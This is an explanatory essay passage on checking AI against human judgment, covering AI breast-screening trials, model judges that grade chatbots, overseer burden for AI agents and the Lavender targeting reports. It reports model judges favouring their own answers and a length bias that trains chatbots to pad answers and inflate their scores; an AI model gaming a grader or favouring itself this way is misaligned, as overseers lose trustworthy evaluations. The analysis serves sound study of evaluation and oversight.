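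Sensitivity cannot distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, because finding a harmless cancer counts as a success. If AI support had found the same 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and left interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74% to 78%. To tell the two apart, researchers need to see whether the AI group has fewer cancers in later rounds.

### One product in many clinics

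As in content moderation, one AI product can make the same mistake everywhere it is used. If it tends to overlook a certain faint pattern, MASAI's arrangement would also send those mammograms to a single radiologist. That radiologist would still be a safeguard, but not a fully independent one, because they would see the low score before deciding.

Programmes can reduce this risk by using different products in different places and tracking interval cancers separately for each. They also have to repeat the checks after updates. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and the Norwegian comparison showed that a new version can improve on one measure and not on another.

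Results from one country may not carry over to another. MASAI used a single product in Sweden. PRAIM was more varied, with mammography machines from five manufacturers, and detection rose in every age and breast-density group the researchers examined. Neither study's main results include the AI's performance by women's ethnic background.

### Who will train the next readers

Screening programmes will still need radiologists in 2040 who are good enough to overrule the AI. Radiologists learn partly by reading thousands of mammograms and comparing their opinions with a colleague's, but in MASAI's AI group only one radiologist read most women's mammograms. Trainees might still learn faster from fewer, more difficult cases, and senior radiologists could spend some of the time they save on teaching. Colonoscopy studies on loss of skill conflict, so they do not settle which effect is stronger. A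 programme could find out by regularly testing its readers on mammograms with known outcomes, as Britain's PERFORMS scheme does.

If AI lets a screening programme manage with fewer readers, the programme may also train fewer, which would make the reduction hard to reverse. A hospital that drops its second reader can bring one back a year later, but training a new generation of readers takes much longer.

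### What programmes have decided

Britain has decided to run a trial before changing its programme. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, researchers will randomly assign whole clinic days to one of three arrangements:

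- Two people read each mammogram, as now.
- One person reads it, and AI then looks for cancers that person may have missed.
- AI reads it first. One person then reads it if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two if it is high.

Disagreements and all mammograms with a very high AI score go to human arbitration. The second and third arrangements differ in whether people see the AI's opinion before forming their own, so the trial may also show how much automation bias matters in routine work. Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random, and the researchers will compare results by ethnicity, income and breast density.

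The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) promises women that at least two human experts will make "final decisions about cancer detection". This presumably refers to decisions to recall a woman, because a second person may never see a mammogram that the AI and one human reader both classify as clear.

The government announced EDITH in February 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* said the trial would start that April with five AI products. But recruitment began in November 2026, with four companies, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. In the meantime, a Scottish evaluation found that AI could increase detection by 10.4% and cut workload by more than 30%, according to *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*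 (2026), a sponsored Times Higher Education page. The evaluation team included developers from the company whose AI it evaluated.

Staff shortages are a major reason for the trial. Fiona Gilbert, who leads EDITH with Sian Taylor-Phillips, told the BBC that Britain has a "huge shortfall" of radiologists while the number of scans grows by 8% a year. At the launch, Independent Nurse wrote that the technology lets one specialist safely do a job that now takes two, although the trial is meant to test whether it does. It added that success could free hundreds of radiologists and other specialists for other work. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

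Ireland's health service is also "exploring" AI for breast screening because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). Radiographers take the images, so software that only reads mammograms would do little to ease that shortage.

Managers of these programmes want to cut readings because they lack staff, not because readers disagreed too often. Trials such as MASAI give them evidence that they can do so without missing more cancers, though the shortage could still affect how much evidence they wait for. The NHS will change its procedures only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice, according to a University of Cambridge statement reported by 张 (2026) in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*.

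EDITH's criteria are much better than an agreement target. To succeed, an AI arrangement must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading and lead to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Finding harmless cancers would help the AI meet the first criterion, though Taylor-Phillips has said the researchers want to avoid overdiagnosis. They will record the size, type and grade of each cancer.

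They will also count interval cancers and the cancers found at the next screening, three years later. But they plan to publish their main analysis before those figures exist. If that analysis is favourable, the NHS will have to either wait several more years with too few radiologists or drop second readings before it knows how many cancers the new arrangement missed.

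## Human raters and the model judges that replace them

Breast screening programmes can eventually check their readers against interval cancers, but companies that build chatbots rarely have a comparable check. If a chatbot gives two sensible replies to somebody who is grieving, no later event will show which was better. Developers have therefore relied on people's opinions, and they now often replace those people with a model judge, which is a language model that grades outputs. To justify the switch, researchers usually show that the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.

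During training, human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. A model judge can make the choices instead of the raters. *FairJudge* (2026) describes such judges as a practical tool for both this kind of training and evaluation.

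Raters also grade finished models, either by comparing their answers or by checking each answer against a list of criteria. A model judge gets the same question, answers and instructions as a rater and returns a verdict. People who use AI agents approve or refuse the agents' requests to, for example, delete a file or send an email, and a developer can have another model screen those requests.

### GPT-4 and the 85% figure

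Later work builds on the argument in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In the study, six chatbots answered 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers and chose a winner or declared a tie.

| | GPT-4 and a person agreed | Two people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| First question, ties included | 66% | 63% |
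| First question, ties excluded | 85% | 81% |
| Follow-up, ties included | 66% | 67% |
| Follow-up, ties excluded | 85% | 82% |

Zheng's team reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, and that the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. These widely quoted figures exclude ties. The team showed GPT-4 each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and counted a changed verdict as a tie. The 85% therefore leaves out more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, including those in which GPT-4 contradicted itself.

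A judge can also exceed the rate at which people agree with each other just by being consistent. Suppose that on every question 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. Its choices are no better than the majority's, and it scores higher only because it never picks the minority's answer. That may suit developers who want to please most users, but the higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than people at recognising a good answer.

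Many of the comparisons were also easy, because the six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to a model with no chat training. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two chatbots were closely matched, and almost always when one was far better. Judges from that period were often wrong on harder comparisons. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge built on GPT-4o picked the better response 51% to 75% of the time, depending on the category, while random guessing would have scored 50%.

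When people disagreed with GPT-4's choice, Zheng's team also showed them its reasoning. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The reasoning may have helped them see something they had missed, or they may have deferred to GPT-4, as radiologists deferred to AI in the experiments on automation bias.

### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI brought the same argument to medicine in 2025 with HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers to health questions against physicians' criteria, such as referring people to emergency care when they need it. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To validate GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) later analysed these grades in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5%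 of cases.

HealthBench measures agreement with a score called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", the calculation is

F1 = 2 × (both graders say "met") ÷ [2 × (both say "met") + (only one says "met")]

The same calculation for "not met" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. This prevents a grader from scoring well by marking every criterion as met. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so such a grader would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

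GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. The physicians' 77% pass rate and 22.5% disagreement rate make it possible to work out what other graders would score, if every case had two physicians, as 94% of them did:

| Grader | Macro-F1 against the physicians' grades |
|---|---|
| Ticks every box | 0.44 |
| A second physician | about 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 |
| Always right when both physicians agree | 0.80 to 0.86 |

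GPT-4.1 matched physicians about as well as they matched each other. But it must sometimes have contradicted both physicians when they agreed, or it would have scored at least 0.80. On these figures, the physicians' own disagreement explains only part of the shortfall, although Borgohain and Mariathas think it best explains the score. One physician's grade is a modest standard to match, because any individual is sometimes careless or eccentric.

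By 2026, medical benchmarks commonly compared a grader with the level of agreement between physicians. *LiveMedBench* (2026) uses HealthBench's method on 50 cases, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) calls agreement between physicians a realistic reference point for a judge. In *ClinConsensus*, however, that agreement ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which of 11 AI models had written the answers. A judge that scored 0.75 on every model's answers would therefore look better than physicians on one model's answers and worse on another's.

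The result also depends on what researchers compare. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, reports that its main model grader scored about 0.85 against a final set of physicians' labels. Two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same labels, and 0.756 against each other. The grader looks better than the physicians when its score is compared with 0.756, but worse when all three are scored against the final labels. The physicians had an advantage in the second comparison if their own grades helped to determine those labels, so a fair comparison would probably fall somewhere in between. In an indirect check on English cases, the graders scored at most 0.674 against individual physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

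Some researchers set a pass mark in advance. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts its automated grader if it scores no lower than the bottom quarter of physician reviewers, or if the 95% confidence interval around its score includes the reviewers' average. The second condition is easier to meet when the evidence is weak, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval, which is more likely to include the average.

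Once researchers have validated a grader, others can easily reuse it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 with HealthBench's instructions to check 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 criteria. The researchers first repeated the validation on a sample of the physicians' grades and got 0.707, almost exactly the original score. But those grades cover only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, which made up 15% of the criteria in the new study. Physicians had written the other 85% for particular conversations, and the validation does not show how well GPT-4.1 applies them.

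Few researchers could afford to have physicians make 41,180 decisions, so it would be misleading to say that the model judge replaced them in that study. Cost was also the original motive for model judges. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and presented GPT-4 as a substitute, citing the agreement figures as evidence that it was good enough. People still write the criteria and supply the grades used for validation, but they do this once. The judge may then run for years on answers from models that didn't exist when the physicians did their grading.

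### The alternative annotator test

None of these agreement figures comes with a generally accepted rule for when a model is good enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one. An annotator is a person who labels data, for example by marking comments as toxic or harmless. The test works like this:

1. At least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
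2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they count how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person they set aside. Whichever has more support wins the item, and if support is equal, both win.
3. They calculate the share of items the model wins, ρᶠ, and the share the person wins, ρʰ.
4. They use a t-test to check whether ρᶠ is significantly greater than ρʰ − ε. The allowance ε reflects the money and effort the model saves. Calderon's team recommends 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
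5. They repeat this for each person, with a stricter threshold for significance because several related tests give more chances of a false pass. The model passes overall if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose three experts and a model label 100 items. With one expert set aside, the model and that expert tie on 80 items, the model wins 8 and the expert wins 12. Counting ties as wins for both, ρᶠ is 0.88 and ρʰ is 0.92, so the expert did slightly better. The test statistic is the gap minus the allowance, divided by the standard error:

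t = (0.04 − 0.2) ÷ 0.045 ≈ −3.6

This is highly significant, so the model beats the expert and could replace them. If the person were a crowd worker with the same record, ε would be 0.1 and t would be about −1.3, which is not significant, so the model could not replace the crowd worker.

The allowance is larger for experts because they cost more, so a model that replaces them saves more. But people tend to hire experts when mistakes are serious, which is an argument for a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues let researchers choose another value if they can justify it, for instance by the consequences of mistakes. With the allowance, ε, above 0.3, the models they examined passed on almost every dataset, and with ε below 0.05 they failed on almost every one. This exit criterion includes cost, but researchers at least have to state how much accuracy they are willing to trade for savings.

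The test also assumes that the people's collective opinion is the best available approximation to the truth, so the researchers recommend using experts wherever possible. It works poorly if the people are careless, because a mediocre model can beat them, so researchers who use it should report how well the people agreed. It needs at least three people because two have no consensus to compare the model with.

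Human labels must also vary enough to reveal a model judge that gives every item the same rating. In one dataset of summaries, 89% of the consensus ratings for factual consistency were the top score, 5. A model that always answered 5 would pass, much like a reviewer who gets a high agreement score by approving everything. Calderon's team suggests giving more weight to the rarer ratings in such cases.

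On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six 2024 models tested passed with some form of prompting. None passed on the comparisons from Zheng's study, where GPT-4's agreement with people had seemed impressive. Most of those items had only two human labels, which is too little evidence to show that the models were worse than people.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026; updated November 2026) draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement on the panel changes. The model passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. The test works even if different people labelled different items, as in 11 of the paper's 20 datasets.

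The 18 models tested passed in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt and 47% with the best prompt for each. These averages include 11 small open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. On some tasks, including judging hate speech and how persuasive a text is, every model failed. A model's validation on one task is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

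One dataset, of photographs of everyday objects and animals, had independent right answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person on this dataset passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are nearly always right, as they were for 94% of these photographs. It is weaker evidence for tasks on which people disagree for good reasons, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect mistakes the model shares with the people.

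### How majority labels erase a minority

Calderon's team proved that, for tasks with a fixed set of labels, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. Such a judge ties with the person set aside if that person voted with the majority, and otherwise wins because more of the others agree with it. A judge that gives the same answer as a well-informed minority loses, even when the minority is right.

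Majority labels can therefore hide what a minority knows, as in the earlier example of the local moderator who understood slang that experienced reviewers missed. Suppose ten people label 100 online comments. Only three of them recognise a coded insult in 20 of the comments and mark those as toxic, but everyone agrees about the other 80. The majority labels record all 20 insults as harmless, so the three raters each match the labels 80% of the time, while a model that reproduces the labels scores 100%. Recruiting another hundred people in the same proportions would only make the wrong labels look more reliable.

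It would help to ask the same three people again a month later. If they mark the same 20 comments, their labels reflect a stable opinion and not a lapse of attention. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) bases a measure on this idea. It estimates how consistent each person is with themselves, uses that to filter out random variation, and compares a model's predictions with each person's stable opinions instead of with a single majority label.

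On a task of detecting toxic comments, this lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.73. The score, ROC AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A better classifier could not close the whole gap, because no single answer can match people who consistently disagree with each other. Unlike the higher score, the lower one reflects how many people's considered views the classifier contradicts.

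In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that dataset builders usually treat variation in human labels as noise and try to minimise it, although some of it arises because questions are subjective or have several plausible answers. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the person labelling, the data and the context, and finds it even in tasks that seem objective.

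Researchers can also choose a worse judge model if they ignore that some tasks have more than one correct rating. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the judge chosen with common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen when the researchers accounted for multiple correct ratings.

There are good arguments on the other side, since a minority's consistent view can be a prejudice and most people who collect labels want to know what the group as a whole thinks. Omar and colleagues design their main test for that purpose and offer a separate version for researchers who want a model to represent each group.

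The researchers tried the separate version on DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety by people of different ages, genders, races and levels of education. Four models passed when the researchers pooled everyone's ratings, but only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three, all proprietary models from Google and OpenAI, failed among Latinx raters. These failures may partly reflect the smaller amount of data in each group, and agreement on DICES was low to begin with. Still, a developer who looked only at the pooled result would have had no reason to investigate.

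He and colleagues go further and require a model to leave agreement on a panel roughly unchanged. Under their rule, a model that makes the panel much more consistent fails because it doesn't behave like one of the people. Their model passed with people rating films, but they could not show that it passed with people assessing political claims.

No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so its data can't show how much of their disagreement would persist if they graded the cases again. Differences in how strict physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their grades, so replacing the harshest and most lenient ones would achieve very little. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with about 13% of cases where nothing was uncertain and about 13% where medicine had no settled answer.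 A clearer question may resolve many of the disagreements in the first group, but a developer who saw only a grader's average score would not think to write one.

### Faults that repeat themselves

Model judges have faults too, and Zheng and colleagues documented several in 2023 models. The judges often preferred whichever answer came first. When two answers were nearly equivalent, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and an early version of Claude only 24%. Some judges also preferred longer answers that added no information. The researchers took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude judged the longer version better in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%.

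GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own answers, giving themselves win rates about 10% and 25% higher than people did. GPT-3.5 did not, and the researchers had too little data to be sure of the effect. In 14 of 20 mathematics trials, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve on its own. This fell to 3 of 20 when it first worked out its own solution and used that as a reference.

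These figures describe old models, and some of the faults are easy to correct once known. For example, showing each pair in both orders exposes an order effect. To guard against favouritism, *JHealthBench-L* also reports results from a second grader whenever the first comes from the same developer as a model it is grading. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) tests panels of different models, which can reduce the effect of one model's quirks but not of quirks they all share. That study, too, treats votes from the public as the right answers.

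Adding examples to GPT-4's instructions raised its consistency between the two orders from 65% to 77.5%. Zheng's team decided against using them by default, partly because they cost more and partly because greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy.

Newer judges are not perfectly consistent either. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reran GPT-4.1 as a HealthBench grader on another day, with its randomness setting at zero. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed for 13% of 1,921 pairs of answers. The overall results hardly moved because the changes largely cancelled out.

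Errors in the same direction add up, and they matter most when a judge's verdicts are used to train another model. Imagine 100,000 pairs of equally good answers, one longer than the other in each pair. If human raters choose at random, the longer answer will win about 50,000 times, give or take a few hundred, and the reward model will learn nothing about length. If a judge picks the longer answer 55% of the time, it will win about 55,000 times. The reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, and the chatbot trained with it will start to pad its answers. If the developer then evaluates the chatbot with the same judge, the padding will raise the chatbot's score.

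Zheng's results include a hint of how a judge's score can drift away from other qualities. The researchers compared versions of a small model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on GPT-4's rating of its answers:

| Version of the model | MMLU | GPT-4's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Trained on 3,000 selected conversations | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Trained on the full set of conversations | 47.1 | 6.00 |

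The first jump in GPT-4's rating is reasonable, since a model with no chat training is frustrating to talk to. The last two rows are more worrying because the fully trained model scored almost ten points higher on the knowledge test, but GPT-4 rated it practically the same. A developer who trained only for GPT-4's approval would have had little reason to continue past the first 3,000 conversations. Human raters might not have noticed the difference either, because their questions did not test the same knowledge.

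Human raters can also share a preference for long or flattering answers, and a reward model will learn it just as readily. But people's faults vary, and a developer can ask raters why they chose an answer. A single model judge may pass one set of faults on to the next model. If that model then judges its successor, the developer needs an independent check, such as testing whether code runs or asking people who have not seen the judge's verdicts.

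### Approving what an agent does

Developers of AI agents can count how often users approve the actions their agents propose. If users almost always approve, the developer has a tempting argument for automating the decision: most of the requests are harmless, the interruptions waste people's time, and an automated check could handle the requests instead.

The approval rate supports only part of that argument, because it doesn't show how many of the approved requests were dangerous. Users with approval fatigue may have let some dangerous requests through, and a check trained on their decisions would learn to do the same.

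A developer can make a better case by sorting requests according to what could go wrong. An agent probably doesn't need permission to read a file in its own folder, but it does need permission to delete a customer database. Removing the trivial requests may also make people more careful with the rest.

Some interruptions are plainly a waste. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask questions they could answer themselves. A user might tell an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent would ask which draft, although only one was addressed to Sam. Four of the five small models asked needless questions like this on 84% to 90% of clear requests. The researchers adjusted the models' internal activity at the moment of decision, which removed most of the simulated burden on the overseer and kept the questions worth asking.

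They calculate the overseer's burden as

B = (W + 2I) ÷ N

where N is the number of tasks, W is how many the overseer watches and I is how many times the overseer steps in. The overseer here is a computer program that stands in for a person, and human annotators largely agreed with its decisions. Each intervention counts as a cost, which makes sense when it consists of answering a pointless question. Failures in tasks that nobody watches cost nothing.

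The formula could therefore reward an organisation for watching fewer tasks. An overseer who watches 50 of 100 tasks and steps in 20 times has a burden of 0.9. If the same overseer watches only 10 tasks and steps in 4 times, the burden falls to 0.18, although the agent fails as often. Zavattari and colleagues guard against this by also counting failures across all tasks, watched or not. They can do that because they built the tasks and know the right answer to each one.

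## Military targeting, European law and meaningful human control

Unlike Zavattari and colleagues, an army that uses software to find people to attack has no answer key, and its mistakes can kill whole families. Campaigners and diplomats have therefore argued about how much control people must keep over such systems, as well as how accurate they are. A similar question arises in European law about civilian decisions, such as whether to grant a loan.

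Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group wanted people, not computers, to control decisions about lethal force and to remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars adopted the phrase, although nobody had defined it precisely enough for an engineer to design for it or a lawyer to test it.

### Tracking and tracing

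Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define the term. They observe that a person can be "in the loop" without controlling anything, for instance if the job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The person may lack information or options, or may not understand what the system can do. They propose two conditions that a system must meet.

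They call the first one tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design or use it. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that knowing something requires more than happening to be right about it. A method tracks whether children are present at a target if it would report them when they are there and not when they aren't. If their presence would lead the commander to call off the attack, the system must call it off too.

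Their example of a failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by recognising snow, because most of the wolves in its training photos stood in snow and the huskies didn't. A reviewer who also went by the snow would always agree with the classifier, even if somebody swapped the backgrounds and made both of them wrong.

A consistency score covers only half of tracking. If testers change the background and the answer stays the same, the score can show that the system is unaffected by details that shouldn't matter, but not that it responds to facts that should. Software that classed everybody as a combatant would be perfectly consistent but would track nothing. To test the other half, testers must change a fact that matters, such as whether children are in the building, and see whether the answer changes.

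The second condition, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood the system and can fairly answer for what it did. That person need not be the one who pressed the button. A drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a thought experiment in which a captain tells Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. On one reading, responsibility for the death traces back to the captain who set up the choice.

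An agreement score doesn't identify anyone who meets this condition. The captain's case suggests where to look for responsibility when an employer punishes disagreement. If a reviewer approves a bad output because the last colleague who objected lost their job, much of the responsibility lies with the manager who set the target.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. People can also disagree about whose reasons a system should track, and testing the software will not settle that disagreement.

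### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024) is the best-known account of people approving targets that software had chosen. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call.

According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned which characteristics to look for, such as patterns of communication, from data about known members.

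About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why it had picked someone. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described spending about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to check that the target was a man, since the two armed wings have no women. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human".

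Checking the target's sex could not catch the mistake B. called most common, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told the Guardian that they do not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. They described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said their directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

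*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the Israeli army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. But outsiders cannot fully verify what the officers said without access to the army's systems, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

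The army's use of software in choosing targets is therefore well established, but the sample check, the 90% and the 20 seconds rest on anonymous testimony. The two accounts also partly concern different things, since the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Officers could spend 20 seconds on a target even if a written rule requires analysts to examine each one.

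### Ten percent of 37,000

If the officers are right, the sample check served as an exit criterion. It was a better one than naviHealth's target or an agreement score alone would have been, because analysts checked the machine's output against their own reading of the intelligence. The problem is what the army reportedly did with the result.

B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak. If 10% of them had no real link to Hamas, that would be 3,700 people. This figure is an illustration, not a count of people wrongly attacked. The number of names kept changing, the army denies that a kill list existed, and Abraham does not report how many of those marked were attacked.

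The sample also leaves some uncertainty. If the analysts checked 300 names and found 90% correct, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The true error rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 6.6% to 13.4%, which is between about 2,400 and 5,000 people out of 37,000.

A bigger problem is that the 90% applied only to the list the analysts had sampled. According to B., commanders demanded more targets, and on days when too few people had a high enough rating, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people about whom the software is less sure. Suppose the army checked a list of 20,000 names and then lowered the threshold until it had 37,000, and that a quarter of the added names were wrong:

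| | Names | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Names added later | 17,000 | 4,250 | 25% |
| Total | 37,000 | 6,250 | 17% |

The army could still quote its 90%, because nobody had repeated the check.

Whether a name counted as correct also depended on how the army defined a Hamas operative. One officer asked whether the term covered someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left years ago. B. said that when the army used a broader definition, the machine flagged police officers and civil defence workers. If the analysts who checked the sample also used a broad definition, they would have marked such names as correct.

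Ordinary review could have done a lot of good at this error rate. The reviewer from the earlier examples catches 40% of a system's mistakes and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs. Among 37,000 names with 3,700 mistakes, that reviewer would remove 1,480 people who did not belong on the list and 333 who did. The army might find some of those 333 by other means, but it cannot undo a strike on the home of someone listed by mistake.

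The number of mistaken names also understates the harm. Two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The IDF says it assesses the expected harm for each target individually rather than by category.

The officers said the army gave up review for the sake of speed. In a 2021 book, the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 had already described people as a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working 12 hours a day would need about a month. One officer told Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. RUSI likewise concludes that the army's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy. The wish to remove the bottleneck predated the sample check by at least two years, so commanders probably treated the 90% score as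 permission for a change they already wanted. According to the officers, though, the army approved the change only after the check, which would make the score part of the cause.

If the account is accurate, responsibility is easier to trace to the people who set the procedure than to those who carried it out. An officer with 20 seconds and a voice recording could hardly answer for whether the man was a militant. But whoever approved the lists after reading the result of the sample check would have known that about one name in ten was wrong.

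### Are machines more even-handed than soldiers?

B. also defended the system, saying that "the machine did it coldly." Everyone in the unit had lost people on October 7, B. said, and a statistical mechanism deserved more trust than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has developed this argument since the 2000s. A robot does not fear for its life, so it does not have to shoot first when unsure, and it does not take revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Noise in targeting decisions kills people, and nobody should die because the officer on duty was grieving. Like Goldberg's formulas, a machine would apply the same weights to everyone.

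One reply is that Lavender, as B. described it, did not treat like cases alike. Suppose a man has a rating of 70. On Monday the threshold is 75, so he is not a target. On Tuesday the army has run short of targets and lowers the threshold to 65, so he becomes one. The software has been consistent, but whether he is targeted depends on the day, which is what Kahneman and his co-authors call occasion noise. The people who moved the threshold were under the same emotional strain as the soldiers whom the machine was supposed to improve on.

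Even with a fixed threshold, the machine could have been consistently wrong. Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which reprints Abraham's article in English, includes testimony from someone who worked with the team that trained the system, who said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. That would have trained the software to flag people who communicate like civilians. It would have made the same mistake across the whole population, whereas a prejudiced soldier endangers the people they meet.

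Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three broader objections to autonomous weapons. Robots may be unable to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. Letting a machine decide who lives or dies may be wrong in itself, however well it decides. And there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible when something goes wrong. Better technology could resolve the first objection but not the second, and it would resolve the third only if somebody designed it so that a person could fairly be held responsible.

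Arkin's argument is most persuasive for software that can stop an attack but cannot start one. His proposed "ethical governor" withholds permission to fire when a strike would break the rules. Its mistakes may let a militant escape or put soldiers at greater risk, but they do not add anyone to a list of targets. An army could use a machine's steadiness this way and still require a person to approve the strike.

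### American policy and the UN talks

In diplomatic debates, an autonomous weapon is usually one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lavender would fall outside that definition even on the officers' account, because a person approved each target. A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to a system whose targets a person approves in 20 seconds, and an army could avoid the rule by adding a perfunctory human approval.

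American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Biden administration revised in 2023, requires the weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, according to a summary of a Washington Post report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The government had published no new version by late September.

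Countries have discussed international rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A draft from an expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, 2025).

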